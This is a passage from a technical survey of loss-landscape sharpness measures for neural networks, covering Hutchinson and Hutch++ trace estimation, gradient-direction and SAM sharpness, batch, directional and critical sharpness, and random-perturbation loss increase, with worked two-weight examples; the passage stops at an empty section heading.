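The number of probes needed depends on how the curvature is spread over the eigenvalues. The sum of all the squared entries of H equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is tr(H²). Define

r = (tr H)² / tr(H²)

With m Gaussian probes, the standard deviation of the estimate is then √(2/(mr)) times the trace, and with random-sign probes it is at most that. If k eigenvalues are equal and positive and the rest are zero, r equals k. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) calls the ratio r the effective rank and estimates it for a matrix other than the Hessian.

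| Probes | r = 1 | r = 100 | r = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 45% | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 14% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 500 | 6.3% | 0.63% | 0.06% |

The entries are standard deviations as a percentage of the trace. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a larger network needs more probes only if fewer directions dominate its curvature. Skorski cites a worst-case guarantee by Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher for Hessians without negative eigenvalues: 6 ln(2/δ)/ε² probes keep the relative error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. By this guarantee, about 2,200 probes are enough to keep the error below 10% with 95% probability. Skorski's own formula gives a smaller number, but it can't be right as printed, because it gives zero probes for an error of 37.5%.

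Published measurements use far fewer probes than the guarantee requires. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses 10 random-sign probes and reports the trace divided by the number of weights, with the same minibatches for every model it compares. Gamba and colleagues used 100 probes. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) uses 500 when it compares Hutchinson's method with the exact trace on convolutional layers. Ten probes are enough if thousands of directions share the curvature, but if one direction dominates, the typical error with ten probes is 45%, and two networks whose traces differ by a third could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

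One probe can be enough when the estimate is used in training, because errors in single steps partly cancel over thousands of steps. Liu, Yu and Lin (2023), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*, added the trace to the training loss as a penalty, estimating it with 1, 5 or 10 probes at a time. With five probes, a ResNet-18 image network reached 95.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.00% without the penalty. A version that needs less computation sets most of each probe to zero, so it samples only part of the Hessian's diagonal. It reached 95.37% with one probe and took 1.2 times the ordinary training time.

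### When to stop, and on which data

Stopping when the estimate barely changes, as in power iteration, is unsafe for the trace. In the two-weight example, the first two probes give the same estimate half the time. The running average then doesn't change, and the procedure stops at 8 or 4, a third away from the true trace. Successive probes are independent, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that the error is small.

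A better rule is to estimate the error from the Hessian-vector products already computed. The squared length of Hv, averaged over probes, equals tr(H²). In the example, the two probes give 34 and 10, which average to 22, the sum of the squared entries of H. Twice this average, divided by the number of probes, approximates the variance of the Gaussian estimate and an upper limit on the variance of the random-sign estimate. The same average is used in the denominator of r.

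The trace is easier than λmax to measure on minibatches, because the trace of an average of Hessians is the average of their traces. For example, averaging [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 4]] halves λmax but leaves the trace at 4. Small batches therefore add noise but no bias. The batch can also change from probe to probe, whereas power iteration needs a fixed batch. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses one Gaussian probe for each minibatch. Batch normalisation in training mode is an exception, because each example's loss then depends on the others in its batch.

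### Hutch++

Plain Hutchinson estimation does worst when a few eigenvalues dominate. Hutch++, the method of Meyer and colleagues, measures the part of the trace due to those eigenvalues exactly and leaves only the remainder to random probes. With a budget of m Hessian-vector products, it works as follows:

1. Multiply H by m/3 random-sign vectors. The results lean towards the top eigenvectors, as after one round of power iteration.
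2. Turn the results into perpendicular vectors of length 1, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Compute tr(QᵀHQ), the trace within the subspace that Q spans, with another m/3 products.
4. Draw m/3 new probes, remove their components along the columns of Q, and use them in Hutchinson's estimator.
5. Add the results of steps 3 and 4.

In the two-weight example, multiplying the Hessian by the vector (1, 1) in step 1 gives (5, 3), which normalizes to (0.857, 0.514). The curvature along this direction is 4.353, and the remaining 1.647 of the trace lies in the perpendicular direction. A random-sign probe in step 4 contributes either 0.194 or 3.100, so the final estimate is 4.547 or 7.453, with mean 6 and an error of 1.45 in both cases. The average of three plain probes, which takes the same number of Hessian-vector products, has a standard deviation of 1.15, so Hutch++ doesn't improve on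 them for a matrix this small.

The gain comes with larger numbers of Hessian-vector products. Suppose that H has no negative eigenvalues and that Q captures the top k eigenvectors exactly. The next eigenvalue is at most tr(H)/k, since k others are at least as large. The sum of the squared remaining eigenvalues is at most that eigenvalue times their sum, which is at most (tr H)²/k. The bound on the noise in each probe therefore falls by a factor of √k, and averaging over k probes reduces it by another √k. Meyer and colleagues proved that an approximate Q is good enough, so the number of products needed for a relative error ε grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². Dharangutte and Musco showed that the standard deviation after m products is at most 4/m times the trace, so a 1% error takes at most 400 products, while the plain estimator could need 20,000.

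According to *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), no method that uses only matrix-vector products can beat this rate in the worst case, up to constants. Hutch++ does much better on favourable matrices. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, its error also decays exponentially.

When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, the method runs unchanged, but its guarantee is weaker because it bounds the error relative to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues instead of the trace. Meyer and colleagues still found that it outperformed Hutchinson's method in their experiments on such matrices. Memory is the greater obstacle for large networks, since Q has one row per weight. With 400 products and 7 billion weights, Q would occupy 3.7 terabytes.

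*Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) presents an adaptive version that takes an error tolerance and a failure probability, chooses the number of matrix-vector products, and divides them nearly optimally between Q and the probes. A second variant, Nyström++, needs only one pass over the matrix instead of two, but requires that no eigenvalue be negative.

### Following the trace during training

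Plotting the trace over training requires an estimate at every checkpoint, and consecutive Hessians may be similar. Dharangutte and Musco therefore estimate the change in the trace, using the same probe on the old and new Hessians. If the example changes to [[4.2, 1.1], [1.1, 2]], the trace rises by 0.2. A random-sign probe on the difference returns 0.4 or 0, an error of 0.2, while a probe on the new matrix alone has an error of 2.2. Estimating the change takes two Hessian-vector products per probe instead of one.

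Adding up estimated changes lets errors accumulate, so their method, DeltaShift, shrinks the old estimate a little at each step. It rests on the identity

tr(Hₜ) = (1 − γ) tr(Hₜ₋₁) + tr(Hₜ − (1 − γ)Hₜ₋₁)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The first trace on the right is the previous estimate, and random probes estimate the second. With γ = 0.1, an error made 20 steps ago has shrunk to 12% of its original size. The method can choose γ afresh at each step from products it has already computed.

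The saving is larger when the Hessian changes less. Dharangutte and Musco tracked a residual network with 269,722 weights over 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, and measured errors against a Hutchinson estimate with more probes. With the same number of Hessian-vector products, DeltaShift lowered the average error in the trace from 2.5% to 1.7% in one comparison and from 1.9% to 1.5% in another. The version without shrinkage did worse than plain Hutchinson estimation, with errors of 3.7% and 5.0%. Dharangutte and Musco attributed the small gain to the large change in the Hessian between epochs.

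### Fitting parabolas along random lines

Böttcher and Wheeler estimate the trace without Hessian-vector products. They draw a Gaussian vector η, evaluate the loss at w + αη for a range of small numbers α, and fit a parabola to the values. By the Taylor expansion,

L(w + αη) ≈ L(w) + α gᵀη + ½α² ηᵀHη

so twice the fitted coefficient of α² is ηᵀHη, the number that Hutchinson's method computes for the same probe. In the two-weight example the loss along (1, 1) from the origin is 4α², and twice 4 is 8, as before. Since the method needs only the loss, it also works for models whose attention code has no second derivatives.

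Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this method on two artificial losses with 1,001 weights and known traces of 0 and 600. They fitted 50 evenly spaced points with α between −0.05 and 0.05. The estimates converged to the true values about as fast as Hutchinson's with the same random vectors. Both methods converged slowly, needing between 1,000 and 10,000 random directions to keep the errors below roughly 2 to 4. Much of this slowness was due to the Gaussian probes. Both Hessians were diagonal, so a single random-sign probe would have given the exact trace.

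They caution that the method may be less accurate than Hutchinson's, because the range of α must contain enough points while staying where the quadratic approximation holds. The range also has to shrink as the network grows, because a Gaussian vector's length is about the square root of the number of weights. At α = 0.05, the step has length 1.6 with 1,001 weights and 50 with a million. Fifty loss evaluations per probe also take about twelve times as much computation as a Hessian-vector product does in theory.

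### Positive and negative curvature cancel

Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which reduce the trace. The first of Böttcher and Wheeler's artificial losses has 500 eigenvalues of +1, 500 of −1 and one of 0. Its trace is zero, the same as for a perfectly flat surface, although the loss rises along 500 eigenvectors and falls along 500 others. The second has 800 eigenvalues of +1 and 200 of −1, so the point is a saddle, but a minimum could have the same trace of 600.

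Trained networks also stop at saddles. For a ResNet-56 that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, Böttcher and Wheeler found Hessian eigenvalues from −16.4 to 5,007.9. The most negative eigenvalue is tiny next to the largest, but about 305 eigenvalues of −16.4 would cancel the largest one in the trace, and the network has 855,770 weights. Böttcher and Wheeler also trained small 2-layer and 10-layer networks to fit a one-dimensional function, then searched for lower training loss along the Hessian's extreme eigenvectors and along random directions. The lowest loss along the eigenvectors was more than 9% below the lowest along random directions for the 2-layer network and more than 26% below it for the 10-layer network.

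Positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace but not in the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is 1,000 for the first artificial loss even though the trace is 0. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) estimates both quantities from the same Hessian-vector products with random-sign probes. The results agreed fairly well with those obtained by projecting the Hessian onto a low-dimensional subspace.

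### A few steep directions or many shallow ones

A trace of 1,000 may come from one eigenvalue of 1,000 or from 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.01. To second order, a step of length 0.1 from a minimum of the loss can raise the loss by 5 in the first case, but by at most 0.00005 in the second. The effective rank r is 1 in the first case and 100,000 in the second. When negative eigenvalues are substantial, r no longer indicates how many directions are curved. For the artificial loss with trace zero, r is also zero, although 1,000 directions are curved.

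The trace of the whole Hessian also doesn't show which layers are sharp, but it can be split into one trace per layer. The trace is a sum over the diagonal, so the layers' traces add up to the total, whereas their top eigenvalues don't generally add up to λmax. Summing vᵢ(Hv)ᵢ over one layer's weights gives an unbiased estimate of that layer's trace, so the same probe v can be used for every layer.

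Yao and colleagues measured the trace stage by stage in residual networks on CIFAR-10. In a 32-layer network, removing batch normalisation from the last of the three stages raised the trace faster and lowered accuracy more than removing it from either of the others. Removing all batch normalisation raised the whole network's trace to about 10,000, compared with 2,000 for the standard version. In a 20-layer network, the same change lowered the trace, while test accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.3%.

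## Loss increase along the gradient

Gradient-direction sharpness, δL_grad = L(w + ρ g/‖g‖) − L(w), is the rise in loss after a step of length ρ along the gradient g. Unlike λmax and the trace, it depends on the slope of the loss as well as the curvature, and the slope often contributes more.

### Slope and curvature in one number

Putting the step ρ g/‖g‖ into the Taylor expansion gives

δL_grad ≈ ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² · gᵀHg / gᵀg

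The first term is the step length times the slope. The second is ½ρ² times the directional curvature along the gradient.

Suppose training on the two-weight example stops at x = (0, 1), short of the minimum at the origin. The gradient g there is (1, 2), with length 2.236. Hg is (6, 5), so gᵀHg is 16, and dividing by gᵀg = 5 gives a curvature of 3.2 along g. With ρ = 0.1, the slope term is 0.2236 and the curvature term is 0.016, so δL_grad is 0.2396, and 93% of it comes from the slope term.

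| ρ | Slope term | Curvature term | Share due to slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0224 | 0.00016 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.2236 | 0.016 | 93% |
| 1 | 2.236 | 1.6 | 58% |

The slope and curvature terms are equal when the gradient's length is ½ρ times the curvature. At ρ = 0.1, that length is 0.16 if the curvature is 3.2 and 10 if the curvature is 200. The loss increase can therefore mostly reflect slope in a flat network and curvature in a sharp one, and you can't tell which from the number alone. For example, Shin and colleagues measured a δL_grad of 0.703 for a ResNet-32 they trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD. In the quadratic approximation, this value could come from a gradient of length 7 with no curvature, or from a curvature of 141 with almost no gradient. Both are possible because the network's λmax was 265, which is above 141.

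A run that stops early has a larger gradient, and so a higher δL_grad, than one that continues to the bottom of the same valley. Weight decay also keeps the gradient from vanishing. When the loss gradient balances weight decay of strength γ, it equals −γw, so its norm is γ‖w‖. With γ = 0.0005 and ‖w‖ = 40, the norm is 0.02.

At an exact minimum, g is zero, so g/‖g‖ is 0/0 and δL_grad is undefined. It has no natural value there because its limit depends on the path taken to the minimum. In the example with ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.0221 when approaching the origin along the steep eigenvector and 0.0079 along the shallow one.

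### How the gradient lines up with the eigenvectors

Like the curvature in any other direction, the curvature along the gradient is a weighted average of the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … If c₁, c₂, … are the gradient's components along the eigenvectors, it is

gᵀHg / gᵀg = (c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …) / (c₁² + c₂² + …)

Gradient-direction sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it is at most λmax, and equals it only if the gradient lies entirely along top eigenvectors. At (0, 1) in the example, the steep eigenvector has 57% of the weight and the shallow one 43%, so the sharpness is 0.57 × 4.414 + 0.43 × 1.586 ≈ 3.2.

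Close to a minimum, the gradient is H times the displacement from the minimum. Multiplying by H scales the displacement along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the gradient favours steep directions. If the weights in the example are displaced equally along both eigenvectors, 89% of the gradient's squared length lies along the steep one, and the curvature along the gradient is 4.09, well above the average curvature of 3.

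Training can reverse this, because each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, the factors are 0.56 for the steep direction and 0.84 for the shallow one, so after 20 steps the gradient points almost exactly along the shallow eigenvector, with a curvature of 1.59. With η = 0.45, close to the stability limit, the factors are −0.99 and 0.29, so the steep displacement shrinks much more slowly than the shallow one and the curvature along the gradient is 4.41. The loss function and its minimum are the same in both runs, but the curvature term of δL_grad differs by a factor of nearly three.

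In neural networks, the gradient also aligns strongly with the top eigenvectors. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces* tested whether learning therefore takes place along those few directions. Keeping only the part of each SGD update along the top eigenvectors stopped the training loss from falling. Removing that part, which was most of the update, left training as effective as before. The results were the same with momentum, with adaptive optimisers and at the edge of stability. The quadratic example suggests why. With a factor near −1, the weights jump back and forth across the valley, so most of the gradient goes into an oscillation that makes little progress. A δL_grad measured there mostly reflects how steep the valley walls are.

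However, the gradient does not always align with the top Hessian eigenvector. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) measured curvature along several directions while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images and text, on a few examples per class. In one measurement, the curvature was 1,317 along the SGD step and 18,634 along the top eigenvector. In another, the values were 375 and 21,842, so the curvature along the SGD step was less than 2% of the curvature along the top eigenvector.

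### SAM's inner step

The perturbation in δL_grad is the first half of a SAM update. SAM trains for weights whose whole neighbourhood of radius ρ has low loss, so each update needs the point of highest loss in that neighbourhood. Finding that point exactly is impractical, so Foret and colleagues replace the loss by its first-order approximation, L(w) + gᵀε. The step of Euclidean length at most ρ that maximises this approximation is ε = ρ g/‖g‖. If length is measured by the largest entry of ε instead, the step is ρ times the sign of each gradient entry. The Euclidean version gave better test accuracy in their experiment. They tuned ρ between 0.01 and 0.5 and recommend 0.05 as a default, half the radius that Shin and colleagues use for measurement. Doubling ρ doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term.

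δL_grad is thus an estimate of the largest rise in loss within distance ρ. At (0, 1) in the example the estimate is very good: the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2400, and the gradient step by 0.2396. Near a minimum it can be poor, because the slope no longer determines which step is worst. If the gradient there points along the shallow eigenvector, the gradient step finds about a third of the largest rise.

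Foret and colleagues checked the single-step approximation on a wide residual network by taking several smaller ascent steps within the same radius. One step was enough for most of training, but not near convergence. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the batch's training error rate, which they measured instead of its loss, rose by 0.17 with one step, 0.82 with two and 2.26 with five. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 0.82 with one step and 2.82 with five. The extra steps made no difference to test error on CIFAR-10, so the approximation is adequate for training with SAM. It is weaker as a measurement of the finished network, because a single step underestimates the rise most at the end of training.

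*Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (2022) calls the largest rise within the radius the surrogate gap, h, and estimates it with the same gradient step. Near a minimum, h is about ½ρ²λmax, so 2h/ρ² approximates λmax, but only if h is the true maximum. In the example, the gradient step from the shallow side raises the loss by 0.0079. Using that value for h gives 1.58, the smallest eigenvalue instead of the largest.

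For a small enough ρ, the gradient step raises the loss because the slope term dominates. If the loss curves downwards along the gradient, δL_grad becomes negative once ρ exceeds twice the gradient's length divided by the size of the curvature.

### Full-batch and minibatch gradients

SAM computes its inner step on a minibatch, or on a smaller part of one when several processors share the work. Foret and colleagues call the resulting measure m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples that share a perturbation. Each group of m examples gets its own worst direction, so the average loss increase is larger than with a single direction for the whole dataset.

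The slope term shows the effect of batch size most clearly. Suppose that two halves of the data have the gradients (3, 2) and (−1, 2), whose lengths are 3.606 and 2.236, with an average of 2.921. The full gradient is the average of the two vectors, (1, 2), and has length 2.236. At ρ = 0.1, the slope term is therefore 0.292 on minibatches and 0.224 on the full data. The gap widens towards the end of training. For example, if the two gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the full gradient is zero and the full-batch measure is undefined, but each half still gives a slope term of 0.2. A value of δL_grad is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size used to compute it.

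Taking the direction from one batch and measuring the loss on the full dataset gives a third value. Its slope term is ρ times the component of the full gradient along the batch gradient. For the batch gradient (3, 2), that component is 1.94, so the slope term is 0.194, smaller than the other two slope terms.

### Batch sharpness

Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along its own gradient. Under SGD, it levels off at 2/η. Unlike δL_grad, it does not include the slope.

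Two definitions of the average curvature along the batch gradient g_B are in use. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* divides the average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B over batches B by the average of ‖g_B‖². *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) divides within each batch and then averages. Suppose one batch has a gradient of length 1 with curvature 100 along it, and another has a gradient of length 3 with curvature 20. The first definition gives (100 + 180)/10 = 28, because it gives more weight to batches with large gradients. The second gives (100 + 20)/2 = 60.

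A similar-looking ratio has a quite different meaning. It puts the full-batch Hessian H between the minibatch gradients and divides by the squared length of the full gradient:

E[g_BᵀHg_B] / ‖g‖²

When the loss fluctuates without falling, one SGD step changes it by zero on average, so −η‖g‖² + ½η²E[g_BᵀHg_B] = 0 and the ratio E[g_BᵀHg_B]/‖g‖² equals 2/η. This holds even on a one-dimensional quadratic loss at a small learning rate, where noise alone keeps the weights moving. A ratio of 2/η is therefore evidence that the weights oscillate, but not that curvature is limiting the training.

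*Edge of Stochastic Stability* separates the two cases by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch partway through training. These changes made the loss spike only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. The other ratio was at 2/η for most of training, including periods when the same changes caused no spike.

The full-batch λmax settles below 2/η under SGD, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offer an explanation. Minibatch noise adds to the oscillation along the top eigenvector. Larger swings strengthen the third-order term of the loss, which pushes λmax down, so the balance between this push and the tendency of λmax to rise lies at a lower value. They derive the gap as

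2/η − λmax ≈ ησ²s / 4a

where σ² is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the top eigenvector, s is the strength of the downward push and a is the strength of the upward tendency. Their measurements on several image networks agreed with the formula. If s and a stayed constant, doubling the batch size would roughly halve the gap, since it roughly halves σ². *Edge of Stochastic Stability* found no such simple law when it plotted the gap against batch size. Both results can hold if s and a depend on the path that training takes.

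Momentum lowers the level at which batch sharpness settles when batches are small and raises it when they are large. For SGD with momentum coefficient β, Andreyev and colleagues found that batch sharpness levels off near 2(1 − β)/η with small batches and near the full-batch limit, 2(1 + β)/η, with large ones. At η = 0.005 and β = 0.9 these are 40 and 760, compared with 400 without momentum. In their experiments on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, small meant at most 16 images. They explain the lower level by the fact that momentum adds up many past gradients, which makes the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), here 0.05, and 2/0.05 is 40. Intermediate batch sizes, which are common in practice, give levels between the two. These experiments used image classification with a squared-error loss, so the levels may differ for language models with cross-entropy.

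### Directional sharpness

Optimisers such as Adam don't step along the gradient, so the curvature along the gradient doesn't measure the curvature along their steps. *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (Pan and Li, 2023) defines directional sharpness as vᵀHv, the curvature along the optimiser's update, where v is that update scaled to length 1.

Suppose the slope along the update is −a and the curvature is κ. A step of length s changes the loss by −as + ½κs². The best step has length a/κ and lowers the loss by a²/(2κ), so an update with a gentler slope can lower the loss more if its curvature is low enough. At (0, 1) in the two-weight example, the gradient direction has slope 2.236 and curvature 3.2, and its best step lowers the loss by 0.78. Newton's method steps towards the origin. In that direction the slope is only 2, but the curvature is also lower,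 at 2, and the best step lowers the loss by 1 and reaches the minimum.

Pan and Li trained a transformer on machine translation and computed the updates that different optimisers would make at the same point, so that differences in the optimisers' paths could not affect the comparison.

| Update | Directional sharpness | Relative to SGD |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.67 | 1 |
| Normalised SGD | 0.72 | 0.083 |
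| Adam | 0.25 | 0.029 |
| Lion | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| Adafactor | 0.00006 | 0.000007 |

Lion and Adafactor are other optimisers that rescale each weight's step. Pan and Li trace SGD's high directional sharpness to a small fraction of the weights, which have much larger gradients than the rest and account for most of the curvature along the update. Capping the largest 10% of gradient entries lowered SGD's directional sharpness from 8.67 to 0.53. These values come from a single training step, and the pattern may be specific to transformers. On a residual network for images, the adaptive methods' directional sharpness could be worse than SGD's.

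The same weights can have a different directional sharpness for each optimiser, so the measure describes how an optimiser moves through the loss surface better than it describes the solution the optimiser reaches.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues define a version of directional sharpness that needs no Hessian-vector products. They take an optimiser's update direction Δ and find the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest learning rate at which a step of −ηΔ raises the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c. Setting the quadratic approximation of the change in loss, −ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ, to zero gives

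2/η_c ≈ ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg

For gradient descent, Δ equals g and the right-hand side is the curvature along the gradient. For Adam-style updates, it differs from Pan and Li's measure, which divides by ΔᵀΔ. With the earlier divisors of 4 and 1, the update at (0, 1) is (0.25, 2). Kalra and colleagues' ratio is then 9.25/4.25 = 2.18, and Pan and Li's is 9.25/4.06 = 2.28. Kalra and colleagues' ratio is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, so it cannot exceed their maximum, here 2.207. Pan and Li's measure is bounded by the raw λmax instead, so it can exceed that maximum, as it does here. With momentum, the weighted-average result holds only approximately.

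The search for η_c starts from a guess and doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss after the step crosses the current loss. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval until its ends differ by less than a sixteenth.

At (0, 1), the loss is 1 and a gradient step with learning rate η gives 1 − 5η + 8η². From a first guess of 0.4 the search goes as follows:

| Learning rate tried | Loss after the step | Remaining interval |
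|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | above 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.12 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.6 to 0.65 |
| 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.625 to 0.65 |

The midpoint of the last interval is 0.6375, which gives a critical sharpness of 3.14, compared with the exact value of 3.2. Kalra and colleagues report that the search typically takes five or six forward passes, because η_c changes little from one training step to the next and the previous value is a good first guess.

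Kalra and colleagues compared critical sharpness with λmax in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. With full-batch gradient descent, λmax rose steadily to 2/η, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the same level. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. After reaching 2/η, λmax oscillated above it, while critical sharpness stayed closer to it. The weighted average explains the difference early in full-batch training, because λmax can rise without affecting the step if the gradient points in other directions. Earlier work they cite found critical learning rates of up to 40/λmax, which means critical sharpness can be as low as one-twentieth of λmax.

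In a transformer with about 100 million weights, trained on text with AdamW, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned λmax throughout the learning-rate schedule but stayed below it. Critical sharpness is therefore a better guide to how λmax changes during training than to its size.

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and public checkpoints. It fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a second stage on 50 billion. The learning rate was falling for most of this time, which raises the limit on curvature, so the rise matches what happens in small networks. The absolute values are less reliable than the trend, because the measurement used batches about 60 times smaller than those in training and a rebuilt optimiser state. The original state was not available, so Kalra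 and colleagues rebuilt Adam's running averages over 100 steps with the weights frozen, then averaged the readings over the next 100.

Relative critical sharpness is a variant based on the smallest learning rate at which an update computed from new training data raises the loss on some other data. Kalra and colleagues used it to decide how much of the original web text to keep when training OLMo-2 7B further on mathematics. With little web text in the mix, the relative critical sharpness of the web-text loss was about ten times that of the other tasks, so even small steps would have raised that loss. The curves for the different tasks crossed at a web-text share of about 0.7, which allowed the largest learning rate that harmed none of them. When they trained on different mixes for a billion tokens each, a share of about 0.6, close to the predicted 0.7, gave the best balance between school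 mathematics problems and a general knowledge test.

### Cancelling the slope

Kim and Lee's *A Simple and Efficient Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026 conference paper) also measures curvature along the optimiser's update, estimating it with one or two extra forward passes per training step. Because the update direction includes momentum and rescaling, a single step raises the loss when this curvature exceeds 2/η, whichever optimiser is used, whereas limits on the preconditioned λmax depend on the optimiser.

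One of their two estimators is a symmetric finite difference, which evaluates the loss at equal distances on either side of the current weights. The slope raises the loss on one side by as much as it lowers it on the other, so adding the two changes leaves only the effect of curvature. At (0, 1) in the example, a step of 0.1 along the gradient changes the loss by +0.2396, and the same step backwards changes it by −0.2076. The average of these changes is 0.016, exactly the curvature term of δL_grad. One more evaluation of the loss would therefore separate the slope and curvature terms in δL_grad.

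The other estimator uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change after a small step. For cross-entropy loss, this divergence grows with the square of the step size, at a rate that matches the Hessian's curvature except for a term due to the curvature of the network's outputs. It cannot be negative, so it cannot detect directions in which the loss curves downwards. Kim and Lee tested both estimators on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and AdamW. Both estimates rose during training and then oscillated around 2/η, and the divergence-based one followed the reference curvature cleanly with less computation.

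## Average loss increase under random perturbation

The average loss increase, δL_avg = E[L(w + ρ z/‖z‖) − L(w)], gives every direction equal weight, so it measures the effect of a typical small change to the weights, not the most harmful one. A step along the gradient tests only one direction and can miss most of the curvature.

### Estimating the average by sampling

1. Compute the loss L(w) on a fixed set of examples.
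2. Draw a vector z with one independent Gaussian number per weight.
3. Multiply z by ρ/‖z‖, so that the step has length exactly ρ.
4. Add the step to the weights, compute the loss on the same examples, and subtract L(w).
5. Restore the weights, repeat steps 2 to 4 with a fresh z, and average the differences.

A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, and dividing by its length leaves only the direction to chance.

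In the two-weight example at its minimum, with ρ = 0.1, a first draw of z = (1.2, −0.9) has length 1.5, so the step is (0.08, −0.06) and the loss rises by 0.0116. A second draw of z = (0.3, 0.4) gives the step (0.06, 0.08), and the loss rises by 0.0184. The average is 0.015, the exact value of δL_avg. The average of two draws is usually not exact. It is here because the two draws happen to be perpendicular, and the curvatures along a full set of perpendicular directions always add up to the trace.

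### The limit for small steps

Write u for z/‖z‖, the random direction. By the Taylor expansion, one step raises the loss by about

ρ gᵀu + ½ρ² uᵀHu

The slope term averages to zero, because u and −u are equally likely and their contributions cancel. For the curvature term, the argument behind Hutchinson's estimator applies again, so only the average of the matrix uuᵀ is needed. Its off-diagonal entries uᵢuⱼ average to zero, because flipping the sign of one entry gives an equally likely direction. Its diagonal entries uᵢ² all have the same average, and they add up to 1 because u has length 1, so with n weights each averages 1/n. Hence

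δL_avg ≈ ρ² tr(H) / (2n)

For small ρ, the average loss increase approaches ½ρ² times the average curvature. In the example it is 0.01 × 6 / 4 = 0.015, compared with 0.022 for the worst direction. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) gives the same limit, and ½ρ²λmax for the worst direction.

The slope also cancels out when the weights are not at a minimum. At (0, 1) in the example, a gradient step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2396, but δL_avg is still 0.015. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the slope dominates the worst-case rise when the radius is small, unless the weights are at a critical point. For a network whose training stopped early, the average loss increase therefore measures curvature more cleanly than the worst-case rise. Unlike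 δL_grad, it is also well defined at an exact minimum.

### Noise with and without normalisation

Many papers leave out the division by ‖z‖ and add σz to the weights, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. The average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix I instead of I/n, so the mean rise in loss is

½σ² tr(H)

With σ = ρ, the two conventions differ by a factor of n. In the two-weight example, σ = 0.1 gives 0.03, twice the normalised value. In a network with a million weights, the result is a million times the normalised value, because the length of σz is about σ√n. Setting ρ = σ√n makes the two conventions agree, so σ = 0.01 in that network corresponds to ρ = 10.

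The meaning of ρ varies between papers. Shin and colleagues use it for the length of the step, while Andriushchenko and colleagues use it for the standard deviation of the noise. Under the second definition, ρ = 0.1 moves a ResNet-18, which has roughly 11 million weights, a distance of about 330. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) adds the unnormalised average loss increase, with σ = 0.03, to the training loss as a penalty, and uses ρ for the strength of the penalty. Values of δL_avg from different papers are therefore comparable only if both the noise convention and the number of weights are known.

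The conventions also give different results for networks of different sizes. Adding weights that don't affect the loss lowers the normalised value and the average curvature, but leaves the unnormalised value and the trace unchanged.

In wide networks, unnormalised noise can add up to a long step even when σ is small. Orvieto and Kersting (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, studied training with noise added to the weights before each gradient computation. Perturbations that regularised simple models made the variance explode in very wide networks. Perturbing each layer independently avoided this.

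The trace term can influence training even when it isn't explicitly added to the loss. Zeroth-order optimisation trains without gradients by comparing the loss at w + σz with the loss at w − σz. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* that its average update follows the gradient of the smoothed loss E[L(w + σz)], which is about L(w) + ½σ² tr(H). On a test function with many equally good minima, gradient descent left the trace almost unchanged, while the zeroth-order method lowered it.

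### Tiny values and noisy estimates

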